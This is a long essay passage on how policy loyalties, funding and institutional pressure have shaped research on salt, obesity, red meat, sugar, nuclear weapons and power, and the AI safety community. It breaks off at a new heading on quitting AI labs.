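Industry funding probably does distort this literature more. But the comparison assumes that independent studies give the right answer, and white hat bias, if it exists, would affect those studies. The researchers chose a thirteen-year period in which the field moved from uncertainty to consensus, which helps only if the field reached it for good reasons. Cara Ebbeling, who had led the trial with the home deliveries, also co-wrote the review. And Cope and Allison had measured how scientists describe other people's results, which is different from what the review measured.

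### Two literatures on salt

The World Health Organization advises adults to eat less than two grams of sodium a day, because sodium raises blood pressure. Some researchers argue that very low intakes are also harmful, so cutting everyone's salt could do little good. Trinquart and colleagues collected 269 reports on the question, published between 1978 and 2014. Of these, 54% supported the claim that a population would benefit from eating less salt, 33% contradicted it and 13% were inconclusive.

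| Type of report | Supportive | Contradictory | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary studies | 27 | 34 | 7 |
| Systematic reviews | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Guidelines | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Comments, letters and narrative reviews | 106 | 51 | 19 |

The majority in favour came from commentary on the research. Among reports of original studies, more contradicted the claim than supported it. This count doesn't refute the case for cutting salt, because the studies varied greatly in quality and some concerned patients with heart failure, who may respond differently from healthy people.

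The odds that a report cited another were 1.51 times as high if the two agreed, after Trinquart and colleagues adjusted for the cited report's age, type and journal prestige. A report with a 10% chance of citing a particular opposing report would have about a 14% chance of citing a similar one on its own side. The team concedes that some of this difference comes from scientists citing themselves and their co-authors.

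They also found few collaborations across the divide among the 643 authors. This is partly a result of their method, because they inferred each author's position from that author's papers, and co-authors share their paper's conclusion.

The systematic reviews are more troubling, because readers trust them to gather all the evidence. Ten reviews drew on 48 primary studies, but a study included in one review had only a 27% chance of appearing in another. A reader who trusted one review would therefore have missed most of what another considered relevant. Reviews that favoured cutting salt included 43.7% of the supportive studies, compared with 23.0% in the other reviews. Reviews that reached the opposite conclusion included 41.5% of the contradictory studies, compared with 14.4%. The reviewers may have chosen studies that suited their views, or chosen them for other reasons and then followed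 the evidence they had gathered.

None of this shows which side is right, since astronomers and astrologers also cite their own side. Trinquart and colleagues refused to take a position on salt, and Neal (2016), in *The salt wars described but not explained*, complained that they had not assessed the quality of the studies each side cited. He pointed out that climate science also has polarised camps and vocal advocates, even though there is little real uncertainty about the main question. He thought that, on the imperfect evidence available, current salt consumption was much more likely to do harm than good.

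Neal chaired the Australian branch of a campaign to reduce salt, so he was not neutral, but his objection is correct. He also helped produce better evidence. In 2021 he and his colleagues reported a randomised trial of about 21,000 people, most of whom had already had a stroke, in 600 Chinese villages. Villages that replaced ordinary salt with a mixture containing less sodium and more potassium had 14% fewer strokes. Opponents can still argue that the extra potassium prevented the strokes, but the debate is now about trial results rather than who cites whom.

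A similar citation count would be easy to do for AI safety. Someone could group papers by whether they conclude that AI monitors catch sabotage, then check which papers cite which. If each side ignored the other, that would be a good reason to commission a joint review, but it wouldn't be evidence for either answer.

### Katherine Flegal and the weight of the evidence

In 2004 researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), including its director, estimated how many deaths excess weight had caused in America in 2000. Their figure was later corrected to 365,000. In 2005 Katherine Flegal, another CDC scientist, and three colleagues put the number of deaths from obesity in 2000 at 112,000. They also found slightly fewer deaths among overweight people (those with a BMI from 25 to just under 30) than among people of normal weight.

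Flegal (2021), in *The obesity wars and the education of a researcher*, describes the response to her earlier paper. Walter Willett, who chaired the nutrition department at the Harvard School of Public Health, criticised it to journalists before some of them had reached her. Health groups circulated talking points, one set titled "Damage Control for the Flegal article". A Harvard postdoctoral researcher wrote on a blog that the CDC had retracted her numbers and demoted her. The CDC had in fact accepted her estimate for obesity within a month, and it later gave the paper its highest science award. The researcher apologised and deleted the post.

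In 2013 Flegal and others combined 97 studies of almost three million people and again found slightly lower mortality among the overweight. Willett complained to the director of the CDC. In *Ask the Expert*, on his department's Nutrition Source website, he called the paper "a pile of rubbish" that health professionals and the public should ignore.

Willett went to the public because, he said, a letter to the journal would have come out months later and "nobody would see it" (quoted in ConscienHealth's *Force and Reason*, 2021). He thought people would otherwise stay confused about whether gaining weight was good for them. He organised a panel at Harvard to discuss the findings. Harvard School of Public Health's *Does being overweight really reduce mortality?* records that Flegal was invited and did not attend. She writes that the speakers were almost the same group of critics who had appeared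 at a similar event in 2005.

The critics who insulted Flegal's work also had a serious scientific objection. Illness makes people thin, and smokers tend to be leaner than non-smokers. The Nutrition Source's *Obesity Controversy* argues that Flegal's normal-weight group therefore mixed healthy people with people who were already dying. In a hypothetical study of 1,000 normal-weight people, suppose that 900 are healthy and 5% of them die, while the other 100 have lost weight through illness and 40% of them die. That makes 45 + 40 = 85 deaths, or 8.5%. If 7% of overweight people die, extra weight looks protective, even though only 5% of the healthy normal-weight people die.

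Flegal and her colleagues had tested for this by excluding smokers in one analysis and people who had lost weight in another. They later published several papers that found these adjustments made little difference. Her critics answered that she had not made all the exclusions at once, probably because her sample was too small. Flegal's best reply was that the 2004 estimate had not excluded sick people or smokers either, so the objection could not explain why her number was lower. Critics who accepted the 2004 estimate but rejected hers on these grounds held only hers to that standard.

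Flegal had better data and a better method for estimating deaths from obesity than the paper she was correcting, but her finding about overweight is more doubtful. In 2016 a large collaboration that included Willett's colleague Frank Hu pooled 239 studies, excluded smokers, people with chronic diseases and deaths in the first five years, and found higher mortality among overweight people. Boston University's *Being Overweight May Be Deadlier Than We Think* reports that Andrew Stokes, who had studied the same question, also sided with the sceptics. Flegal considers the 2016 methods questionable, and in 2022 Knowable Magazine described the matter as still under debate. The critics did not need to call anyone's work rubbish to make their argument about illness, which is the stronger one.

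Flegal had taken no position on policy. She writes that people judged her work by whether its findings "supported the goals and objectives of the interlocutors". If so, her findings were the litmus test. This is her side of the story, though Harvard's own pages confirm the tone and the panel. She kept her job and continued to publish. The effect on others is harder to know, but she cites an anonymous researcher who expected fewer academics to risk publishing unwelcome data.

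If a safety researcher found that a feared AI capability was less dangerous than expected, her colleagues could respond the same way, worrying that the public would relax. Even if they were right about the public, they would need a separate argument to show that her finding was wrong.

### The red meat guidelines

In September 2019 a group called NutriRECS, led by the epidemiologist Bradley Johnston, published guidelines in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that advised adults to keep eating red and processed meat at their usual levels. Eleven of the fourteen panel members voted for this, and three wanted a weak recommendation to eat less. In the studies they reviewed, people who ate three fewer servings a week had slightly lower rates of heart disease, diabetes and death. The panel rated the evidence that meat caused the difference as low-certainty, and thought the possible benefit of eating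 less was too small to outweigh most people's attachment to meat. It did not consider the environment or animal welfare.

The scientific argument was about the rating system, which starts observational studies at "low" because people who eat little meat also tend to smoke less and exercise more. Critics replied that nobody can assign thousands of people to eat meat for thirty years, so a system designed mainly for medical treatments will downgrade almost everything known about diet. The panel's defenders answered that the uncertainty is real even if no one can remove it. They have a point, but that uncertainty doesn't favour eating the same amount of meat over eating less. The panel relied on a judgement about what people value to turn the evidence into advice, and someone who cared more about a small risk could read the same reviews and decide to eat less meat.

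Before the papers appeared, the True Health Initiative, founded by the physician David Katz, asked the journal's editor, Christine Laine, to withhold them. Willett and Hu signed the request, but Laine published the papers. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which promotes vegan diets, petitioned the Federal Trade Commission over the guidelines. Laine told the medical journal JAMA that she had received about 2,000 emails in half an hour, most of them apparently from a bot, and that the reaction was angrier than gun owners' response to *Annals* articles on firearm injuries.

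A guideline is advice about what people should do, so opposing it was ordinary disagreement about policy. Asking an editor to hold back the reviews it was based on was different, because doctors would have lost the evidence as well as the advice.

Then each side examined the other's finances. The New York Times reported that Johnston had not disclosed earlier work that criticised official advice to eat less sugar and was paid for by a group that food companies support. He said the money fell outside the three years the journal asked about. *Annals* later published a correction disclosing a grant to him from a Texas A&M University agency, whose funders include the beef industry. In January 2020 JAMA examined the critics and described links between the True Health Initiative and businesses and groups that benefit when people eat plants. Katz had received research money from the California Walnut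 Commission. Texas A&M's chancellor asked Harvard to investigate its own professors.

Both sets of ties were worth disclosing, but neither is evidence about whether meat causes heart disease. Johnston's panel had published its methods and votes, so critics could attack its reasoning directly, and the better critics did.

### What the sugar industry bought

Nutrition scientists have historical reasons to distrust industry money. In 2016, Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz described internal documents of the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body. In the 1960s, the foundation paid Harvard nutritionists $6,500 (nearly $50,000 in 2016 dollars) for a review of diet and heart disease. It suggested the review's aim, supplied articles and saw drafts. The review, published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967, attributed heart disease to fat and cholesterol, played down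 the evidence against sugar, and did not disclose the foundation's funding.

A year later Kearns and her colleagues described a rat study that the trade body had funded at the University of Birmingham in England. Early results suggested that sugar might be harmful, and the funding stopped. The Sugar Association, the trade body's successor, said the study was late and over budget and had coincided with a reorganisation.

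The historians Gerald Oppenheimer and David Merritt Johns, who also worked on the salt study, asked in *Science* in 2018 whether there had ever been a "sugar conspiracy". They argued that industry funding was normal at the time and that journals did not expect authors to disclose it. Like many of their colleagues, the Harvard scientists already believed that fat was the main culprit, for reasons unrelated to sugar money. One of them, Mark Hegsted, later helped shape the government's 1977 dietary goals, which told Americans to eat less sugar.

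The two accounts are more compatible than the word "conspiracy" suggests. The foundation did not have to change anyone's mind if it could find respected scientists who already agreed with it and pay them to write. Such funding still affects a field because the other side doesn't get it, and it is harder to detect than bribery because everyone involved is sincere. The main difference from the manufactured doubt about climate change is that the Harvard group's view was mainstream at the time. AI companies that fund safety research, or a foundation that supports a pause, could have the same effect without asking anyone to say something false.

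### Kevin Hall and the new dietary guidelines

More recent disputes concern ultra-processed food, meaning industrial products such as soft drinks and packaged snacks. *The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research*, a 2025 paper, argues that the strong views people now hold about it show white hat bias. The best-known experiment on the subject is by Kevin Hall of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In 2019 he reported that twenty volunteers ate about 500 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet than on an unprocessed one.

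This made him a natural ally of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became health secretary in 2025 and considers such food addictive. But that March Hall and his colleagues published brain scans of fifty people who had drunk an ultra-processed milkshake. On average, the scans did not show the surge of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward, that addictive drugs produce. In April he left the NIH after 21 years. He said officials had stopped him from speaking freely to a New York Times reporter about the study and had edited his written answers. He said they did this because the study did not fully support their story about addiction. He had also taken his name off another paper after officials objected to a passage on health equity.

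The health department accused Hall of making false claims and called talk of censorship "a deliberate distortion of the facts". It said NIH scientists still gave interviews, in writing or by other means. Comparing the answers Hall wrote with the ones the reporter received would settle part of the dispute. The study was published, so the alleged interference concerned how he could explain it. If his account is right, officials who shared his concern about ultra-processed food penalised him for one result that complicated that concern. This is close to what Flegal describes, except that these officials were also his employers.

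Politics influenced the 2025–2030 dietary guidelines more openly. In December 2024 an advisory committee of scientists, which had also considered how diet relates to income, race and culture, recommended more beans and lentils and less red meat. In March 2025 the new administration's agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, promised guidelines free of "leftist ideologies". She and Kennedy commissioned further reviews from other experts and published the guidelines in January 2026. The guidelines encouraged people to eat more protein, accepted full-fat dairy and beef tallow, and warned against highly processed food, but kept the old limit of 10% of calories from saturated fat.

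Christopher Gardner, a Stanford nutritionist who had served on the committee, objected to the prominence of red meat and other sources of saturated fat. The American Heart Association welcomed the advice on sugar and processed food but worried about the encouragement to eat red meat. Critics also noticed that several of the new reviewers had declared ties to the beef or dairy industries. The campaign group US Right to Know had earlier reported that nine of the original committee's twenty members had ties to food, drug or weight-loss companies.

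Each side could therefore dismiss the other's experts as ideologues or friends of the beef industry without reading their work. The saturated fat limit offers a simpler check because it appears in the new guidelines themselves. It allows about 22 grams a day on a 2,000-calorie diet. A tablespoon of butter contains about 7 grams and a cup of whole milk between 4 and 5, so three cups of milk and a tablespoon of butter use up nearly all of the limit, leaving little for beef.

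## What did policy tests do to research on nuclear weapons and nuclear power?

Governments have more power over nuclear weapons research than over nutrition advice, which they influence mainly by choosing who reviews the evidence. A physicist without a security clearance cannot read the secret documents that weapons research depends on. In 1954 the American government refused to restore the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and had later opposed building the much more powerful hydrogen bomb.

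### Oppenheimer's security hearing

After the war Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, all eight members present advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later.

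The AEC's general manager suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953. Most of the charges in *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (1953) concern his Communist friends and relatives, and his delay in 1943 in reporting an attempt to get secrets for the Soviet Union. The last charges concern policy. Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral and political grounds, and had claimed that it was not feasible and that the country lacked the scientists and facilities to build it. He also alleged that Oppenheimer had slowed the bomb's development by persuading others not to work on it.

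The government had asked Oppenheimer for his opinion on feasibility and staffing, which were technical questions. His doubts were also reasonable, because the design physicists had in 1949 would not have worked, and they did not find one that would until 1951.

A three-man board under Gordon Gray heard the case for four weeks. It concluded that Oppenheimer was loyal, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. According to Time's *THE ATOM*, the majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing" to raise a doubt about him. It also worried that he had used his influence as a scientific adviser to promote convictions that were "not necessarily a reflection of technical judgment". The dissenter, the chemist Ward Evans, wrote that Oppenheimer had not hindered work on the bomb.

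The commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one, a day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract expired, but gave different reasons. The majority opinion of the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) cited "fundamental defects" in his character, chiefly that he had lied to a military intelligence officer about the 1943 approach. It said that neither the commissioners nor the Gray board had attached importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate.

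This is hard to reconcile with what the board wrote. A defender could answer that the board objected to Oppenheimer's conduct after Truman's decision, not to his earlier advice. But requiring enthusiasm for a policy is a test of opinion. In a statement that Physics Today printed in July 1954, physicists pointed out that the board had cleared him of the specific charges about the bomb and then reprimanded him for lacking enthusiasm.

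It is less certain whether Oppenheimer would have kept his clearance if he had supported the hydrogen bomb. The dissenting commissioner, Smyth (1954), noted in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* that officials had known about Oppenheimer's associations for years and had never thought them disqualifying, which suggests that his policy views made the difference. But the rules had also changed. Los Alamos National Laboratory recounts that General Leslie Groves, who had chosen Oppenheimer to lead the wartime project, defended him at the hearing but said that he probably could not clear him under the new regulations. Oppenheimer had also lied about an espionage attempt, which would worry a security officer regardless of Oppenheimer's policy views. Most likely, officials reopened the case because he opposed the hydrogen bomb, but his lies were the reason they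 won.

In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided the AEC's 1954 decision against Oppenheimer because the AEC had broken its own rules. She wrote in the order that the case had less to do with protecting secrets than with discrediting Oppenheimer in debates over nuclear policy. She did not decide whether he should have had a clearance.

The physicists who protested on Oppenheimer's behalf in 1954 warned that an adviser who could lose his position when his recommendations became unpopular might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". Morris's model of an adviser with a reputation to protect makes the same prediction. Nobody can count how often scientists softened their advice, and there is some evidence against the prediction. Eisenhower's science advisory committee of 1957 included Isidor Rabi and Hans Bethe, who had both testified for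 Oppenheimer. Members of the committee later publicly opposed President Nixon over missile defence and a supersonic airliner, so not all of them had learned to be cautious. Nixon disbanded the committee in 1973.

Many scientists at Los Alamos shunned Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's leading advocate, after he testified against a colleague, saying he would feel safer if public matters rested "in other hands". They were at least partly punishing him for his conduct in testifying, but he also disagreed with them about the bomb.

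### The pledge against Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to develop a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was soon known as Star Wars. Its managers began recruiting at universities in 1985. When they advertised how eagerly academics had responded, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, drafted a pledge to refuse SDI funding. Physicists at the University of Illinois organised a similar campaign.

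The version of the pledge on the American Physical Society's website calls SDI "ill conceived and dangerous". Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to do the same. By May 1986, 3,700 university teachers and 2,800 graduate students had signed. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that the signers included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments.

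The organisers targeted the research as well as the policy because they thought Congress would read each university's participation as an endorsement. The Cornell physicist David Mermin told Physics Today in 1985 that "no set of disclaimers" could cancel the approval that every application for funding would imply. Kogut also argued, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, that space weapons would invite a first strike and so make nuclear war more likely.

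Jack Ruina of MIT was also deeply concerned about SDI's goals, but he opposed the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he argued that academics are right to judge the quality of one another's research, but that they damage universities when they start to judge "what cause is just" and press colleagues to choose projects accordingly. His worry was realistic, because a majority had signed the boycott pledge in 59 departments. A young physicist in one of them who declined to sign could expect signatories to vote on her tenure, though this does not show that any of them held it against her.

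A Pentagon official proposed the opposite political litmus test more bluntly. According to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI* (1986), Donald Hicks told senators at his confirmation hearing that he did not want department money to go to anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research". His statement is evidence of what he wanted, but it doesn't show how many applicants he turned down.

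The pledge probably changed little about what scientists studied. A spokesman for the SDI office told the Los Angeles Times that in early 1986 researchers had sent it 3,000 unsolicited proposals, ten times as many as it could fund. The office had an interest in sounding popular, but if the figure is roughly right, other applicants could easily replace scientists who refused its money. Its chief scientist, James Ionson, also said that most signatories worked in fields irrelevant to SDI. Some SDI money went to research that had little to do with missiles. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* described a Cornell engineer who used it to study growing semiconductor crystals.

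The pledge may have mattered more as a message to Congress, but it was a misleading guide to what physicists thought. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to telephone 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society:

| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying SDI systems | 23% | 62% |
| Testing SDI systems | 43% | 49% |
| Basic laboratory research on SDI | 77% | 21% |

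Physicists therefore opposed the policy by a wide margin and supported the research that the pledge asked them to refuse. A second poll used a less careful method and exaggerated the level of agreement. William Shurcliff, a retired physicist, wrote to all 1,505 American residents in the National Academy of Sciences directory and told them in his first sentence that SDI was "doomed to failure". Of the 530 who answered, 461 opposed the programme and 20 supported it.

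Scientists at industrial and government laboratories circulated a letter instead of a pledge to refuse SDI money, because refusing it might have meant resigning. Their letter asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. The random sample suggests that most physicists shared this view. Safety researchers at frontier labs are in a similar position today, since they can sign a statement about their employer's policy more easily than they can turn down their employer's money.

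### A technical review of the same weapons

Rebecca Slayton's *Discursive Choices* examines how the boycott's organisers crossed the boundary between science and politics. The American Physical Society tried to stay on the scientific side. In November 1983 its council authorised a study of directed-energy weapons, the lasers and particle beams that were supposed to destroy missiles in flight.

The society chose people whom both sides would find hard to dismiss. The co-chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate in laser physics, and Kumar Patel, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Other members came from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and the US Military Academy. The group could read classified documents. Two foundations paid most of the cost, although the president's science adviser had offered to arrange government money. The group also left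 costs, arms control and strategy out of its study.

The *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* (1987) compared what each weapon could do with what a national defence would require. The best chemical lasers had produced just over 200 kilowatts and needed to be at least a hundred times as powerful. Excimer lasers, which fire pulses of ultraviolet light, had reached about 10 kilojoules in a single pulse and needed 100 megajoules, ten thousand times as much. The group concluded that, even in the best circumstances, learning whether such weapons could work would take "a decade or more" of intensive research. At the press conference, Patel declined to say whether SDI would work, because "we don't know what 'it' is and what 'works' means".

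Releasing the report took seven months of negotiation. Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* (1987) says the SDI office first considered about half of it classified, and the group rejected a censored version that left out passages it thought crucial. The reviewers judged the final deletions small, although these cuts removed some details of how an attacker could defeat the weapons.

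The society's restraint helped win the SDI office's respect for its technical work. In *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), the office praised the technical chapters and promised to measure its progress against them, but disputed the ten-year estimate, which it said the chapters did not support. It objected most strongly to a separate statement by the society's council that SDI should not control American security planning or arms negotiations. The office said this statement went beyond the study and that the council had not consulted several of the study's members.

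That was a fair criticism, and it gave opponents a reason to discount findings that the council had not written. But a technical report on a contested weapon could hardly have escaped politics. Gwynne observed in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that people interpreted every action connected with the report politically. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos attacked the report, and more than fifty members of Congress asked him to answer the group's reply. He then debated Bloembergen and Patel point by point on ten technical issues in Physics Today. That debate was much easier for a third party to judge than an argument about who signed what.

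### Nuclear winter

The scientists who started the argument over nuclear winter connected their finding to a policy. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues reported in Science that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the land to between −15 and −25°C. Sagan had already announced the result in a popular magazine. In another article that winter, he argued that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that might trigger a nuclear winter.

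The first calculation treated the atmosphere as a single column of air above dry land. It left out the oceans, which store heat, and the winds that carry that heat inland. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model that included both and found a much smaller cooling, of roughly 10°C or a little more in summer. They thought this result made human extinction very unlikely. The smaller cooling could still have ruined harvests and starved people far from any explosion.

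Policy views did predict positions on nuclear winter to some extent. Sagan opposed SDI and wanted large cuts in nuclear weapons. Teller, who championed SDI, emphasised how uncertain the cooling was. Frederick Seitz, who chaired SDI's science advisory committee, helped run an institute that defended the programme and disputed nuclear winter. Oreskes and Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* how the institute later questioned global warming.

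There were important exceptions. Schneider was already well known for urging governments to take climate change seriously, so a preference for reassuring results does not explain his lower estimate. Livermore, a weapons laboratory, also took the original idea seriously. According to an account reposted by the blogger ohomen171 (2024), an internal study there examined how much a nuclear war would cool the climate in August 1983, months before the Science paper appeared.

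Freeman Dyson, a physicist who supported arms control, described this pressure candidly in *Infinite in All Directions* (1988). He wrote that as a scientist he wanted to tear the nuclear winter theory apart, but as a human being he wanted to believe it. A critic who shared Sagan's aims could expect that criticizing the theory would help people who didn't share them. Identity-protective cognition would predict this conflict, although Dyson, unusually, recognized it in himself.

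The dispute resumed in 2007, when Alan Robock, Owen Toon and others calculated that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small weapons could put five million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and cool the world by more than 1°C. In 2018 a Los Alamos team led by Jon Reisner simulated the fires and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash it out. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburb with too little fuel. A Livermore study in 2020 found that both groups could be right, because the cooling was slight when fuel was sparse but large when it was dense.

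Robock campaigns against nuclear weapons and Los Alamos designs them, so each side could dismiss the other as having a stake in the answer. Robock also studies climate, while Reisner's team at Los Alamos had experience in modelling fires. There are too few research groups to separate the effects of politics, employer and discipline.

Congress asked for an outside assessment, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee found the greatest physical uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, which is where Robock and Reisner disagree. Errors there affect every later estimate of temperature, crops and deaths. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee wanted researchers to study the "realm of possible outcomes" more and extreme cases less. Ross (2025), in *How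 Would Nuclear War Affect Climate*, still described scientists as divided.

The two camps could narrow this disagreement without either side first changing its mind about disarmament. They could agree on how much fuel a typical city contains and then run each other's models.

### The Sierra Club and Diablo Canyon

A group can quickly reverse the stance it expects of its members, as the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, did on nuclear power. In 1966 its board accepted a plan by the utility PG&E to build a reactor at Diablo Canyon on the Californian coast. In return, PG&E would spare the Nipomo Dunes, which the club wanted as a park. The club's president, the biophysicist William Siri, favoured nuclear power. Its executive director, David Brower, fought the deal, but members upheld it by about two to one in 1967.

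At first the quarrel was mainly about which stretch of coast to save. Brower lost it, and resigned in 1969 after his candidates lost a board election in which opponents also accused him of overspending. He founded Friends of the Earth, which opposed nuclear power. By 1974 the Sierra Club itself opposed new reactors, citing unsolved problems with safety and waste, and Siri was dissenting from the club by holding a position that had been its official policy eight years earlier.

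The club's history is weak evidence about science, because a campaigning organisation may choose its own policy and the club did not control research grants. It is better evidence against judging someone's commitment to a group's purpose by whether they share its current position. Siri and Brower held different positions, but both wanted to protect the coast.

### Low doses of radiation

Disagreement about nuclear power also affects an older scientific question, which is how harmful small doses of radiation are. Regulators mostly use the linear no-threshold model. It assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small:

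extra risk = slope × dose.

A National Academies review in 2006 estimated that 100 millisieverts, roughly what a person receives from natural sources in 30 to 40 years, would cause about one extra cancer per 100 people. Under the model, 1 millisievert would therefore cause about one extra cancer per 10,000 people. Critics think the body repairs the damage from doses below a threshold, or even that small doses are beneficial.

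The difference between the linear and threshold models matters a lot for policy but is very hard to detect in data. If a million people each received 1 millisievert, the linear model would predict 100 extra cancers and a threshold model none. About 420,000 of those people would get cancer anyway, and chance alone would typically shift that number by about 500. A scientist can therefore hold either view for a long time without seeing data that would force her to change it.

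Institutions have penalised people on both sides of the debate over low-dose radiation. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked for the Atomic Energy Commission at Livermore, began to argue that exposing everyone to the legal limit of radiation would cause many thousands of cancer deaths a year, and they asked for the limit to be cut tenfold. Tamplin lost most of his staff and Gofman lost his funding. In 1972 a National Academies committee concluded that their highest estimate was several times too high, but that the limit was laxer than it needed to be. In 2014 the Department of Energy dismissed Noelle Metting, who managed its low-dose research programme, after she briefed congressional staff about the programme. Republican staff on the House science committee concluded that her managers had punished her for not keeping to their message. The department later closed the programme.

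The evidence about what predicts scientists' views is better here than for nuclear winter. Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers for *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993). Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities saw greater risks than those who worked for federal organisations, private laboratories or as business consultants. These are correlations, and people may choose employers who share their views. The findings also concern nuclear risks in general, so they do not show that politics determines how anyone reads the low-dose data.

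Newer evidence mostly supports the linear model but does not settle the question. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, with no sign that the effect per unit of dose was weaker at low doses. Critics reply that differences in smoking or other habits could produce an effect this small.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear model, which he called flawed in the same order. In January 2026 the energy department then dropped from its own rules the principle that operators should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. A government may decide that cheaper reactors are worth a small additional risk, but Trump's order also answered a scientific question before the regulator had reviewed it. A commission staff member who concluded that the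 evidence favours the linear model would now be contradicting the president, whatever she thought about building reactors.

### Who pays for nuclear policy research

Funders can exert similar pressure without giving orders. In *No such thing as a free donation* (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas investigated whether money from companies that make nuclear weapons, and from governments that rely on them, affects research on nuclear policy. They examined the finances of leading foreign policy think tanks, including the Brookings Institution. Most were in the United States and Europe, and others were in China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. They then interviewed people who worked for the think tanks or dealt with their funding.

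Egeland and Pelopidas found that such funding was common and that it affected what analysts wrote, partly through censorship and partly through self-censorship. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) quotes their advice that scholars, journalists and the public should be alert to these conflicts. Egeland and Pelopidas also report that a sponsorship manager at a company involved in making nuclear weapon systems explained why the company paid think tanks.

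The interviews are good evidence that donors' interests influence some analysts, because employees have little reason to invent a practice that embarrasses their own institutions. But the interviews cannot show how common the practice is. Egeland and Pelopidas looked at funding at one point in time, so their study also cannot show whether an institution's conclusions changed when its donors did. A think tank that already favours nuclear deterrence will attract money from companies that profit from it, much as the Sugar Research Foundation found Harvard scientists who already blamed fat.

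A stronger study would follow the same institutions as their donors change. The MacArthur Foundation, which helped pay for the American Physical Society's review of laser weapons, was one of only two large foundations in the nuclear field before it left. Researchers could compare what its former grantees published before and after it stopped funding them. Studying funding pressure in AI safety would require the same kind of comparison.

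Egeland and Pelopidas want think tanks to disclose their donors. Their own research programme at Sciences Po refuses money from stakeholders on either side of the nuclear weapons debate. This rule limits what funders can demand without requiring researchers to state their views on disarmament.

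## How do tests affect who joins AI safety, what is funded and what is studied?

The physicists who signed the Star Wars pledge gave up one source of grants but kept their jobs. Some campaigners now ask AI safety researchers to quit theirs. In 2023, people in the field were already arguing about whether demands like this would attract or drive away the people the field needs.

### Ngo's two futures

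That year Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, described two ways that AI safety could develop. In the first, it would become the community that knew most about the newest models. The best young machine learning researchers would keep joining its discussions and learn the main ideas about alignment there. When the public demanded regulation, governments could hire from a large pool of people who understood the technology.

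Or AI safety could become more like environmentalism, reaching more people but alienating many of the most competent researchers. Ngo thought he already saw signs of this. Someone had called a friend of his "worse than Hitler", and some people hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because they felt it would contribute to the problem. He feared that campaigners would obstruct useful alignment research, as some environmentalists obstruct nuclear power, and that the regulations they won would be full of loopholes.

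Ngo admitted that he had caricatured both futures. He too wanted AI development to go more slowly, and he objected more to the culture of pause campaigns than to their aims. One critic answered that the opposite story works just as well. A friendly research community might make steady progress on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but too slowly to prevent a disaster, while a mass movement might win legislation and international agreements.

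Another commenter asked Ngo to disclose his employer more prominently, and Ngo did so within the hour. The commenter remembered coming to like advertising more after joining Google and becoming more cynical about it after leaving. This is only one person's memory, but it is the pattern we would expect if salary, rather than loyalty to friends, was affecting the commenter's judgement.

A third critic cited research suggesting that radical activism draws people towards a cause's moderate supporters. That research covered the general public's reactions to climate and animal campaigns, whereas Ngo was worried about machine learning researchers, who may react differently to a campaign against their own work.

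Parts of both futures have since come true. Many employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter about pacing AI development, so years of campaigning for a pause did not stop insiders from supporting something similar. There were also small street protests. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined a March 2026 march on Anthropic's office.

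In the best available count, Stephen McAleese estimated on LessWrong that technical AI safety grew from about 300 full-time workers in 2022 to 600 in 2025, while policy and other non-technical work grew from about 100 to 500. The technical share of the field fell from three quarters to just over half, but the number of technical workers doubled, so pause campaigns clearly did not empty the technical side. They may have slowed its growth, but nobody counted the people who considered the field and decided against it, and the high salaries that companies pay for other machine learning work would explain many of those decisions.

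### Jacob Coxon and the case for quitting

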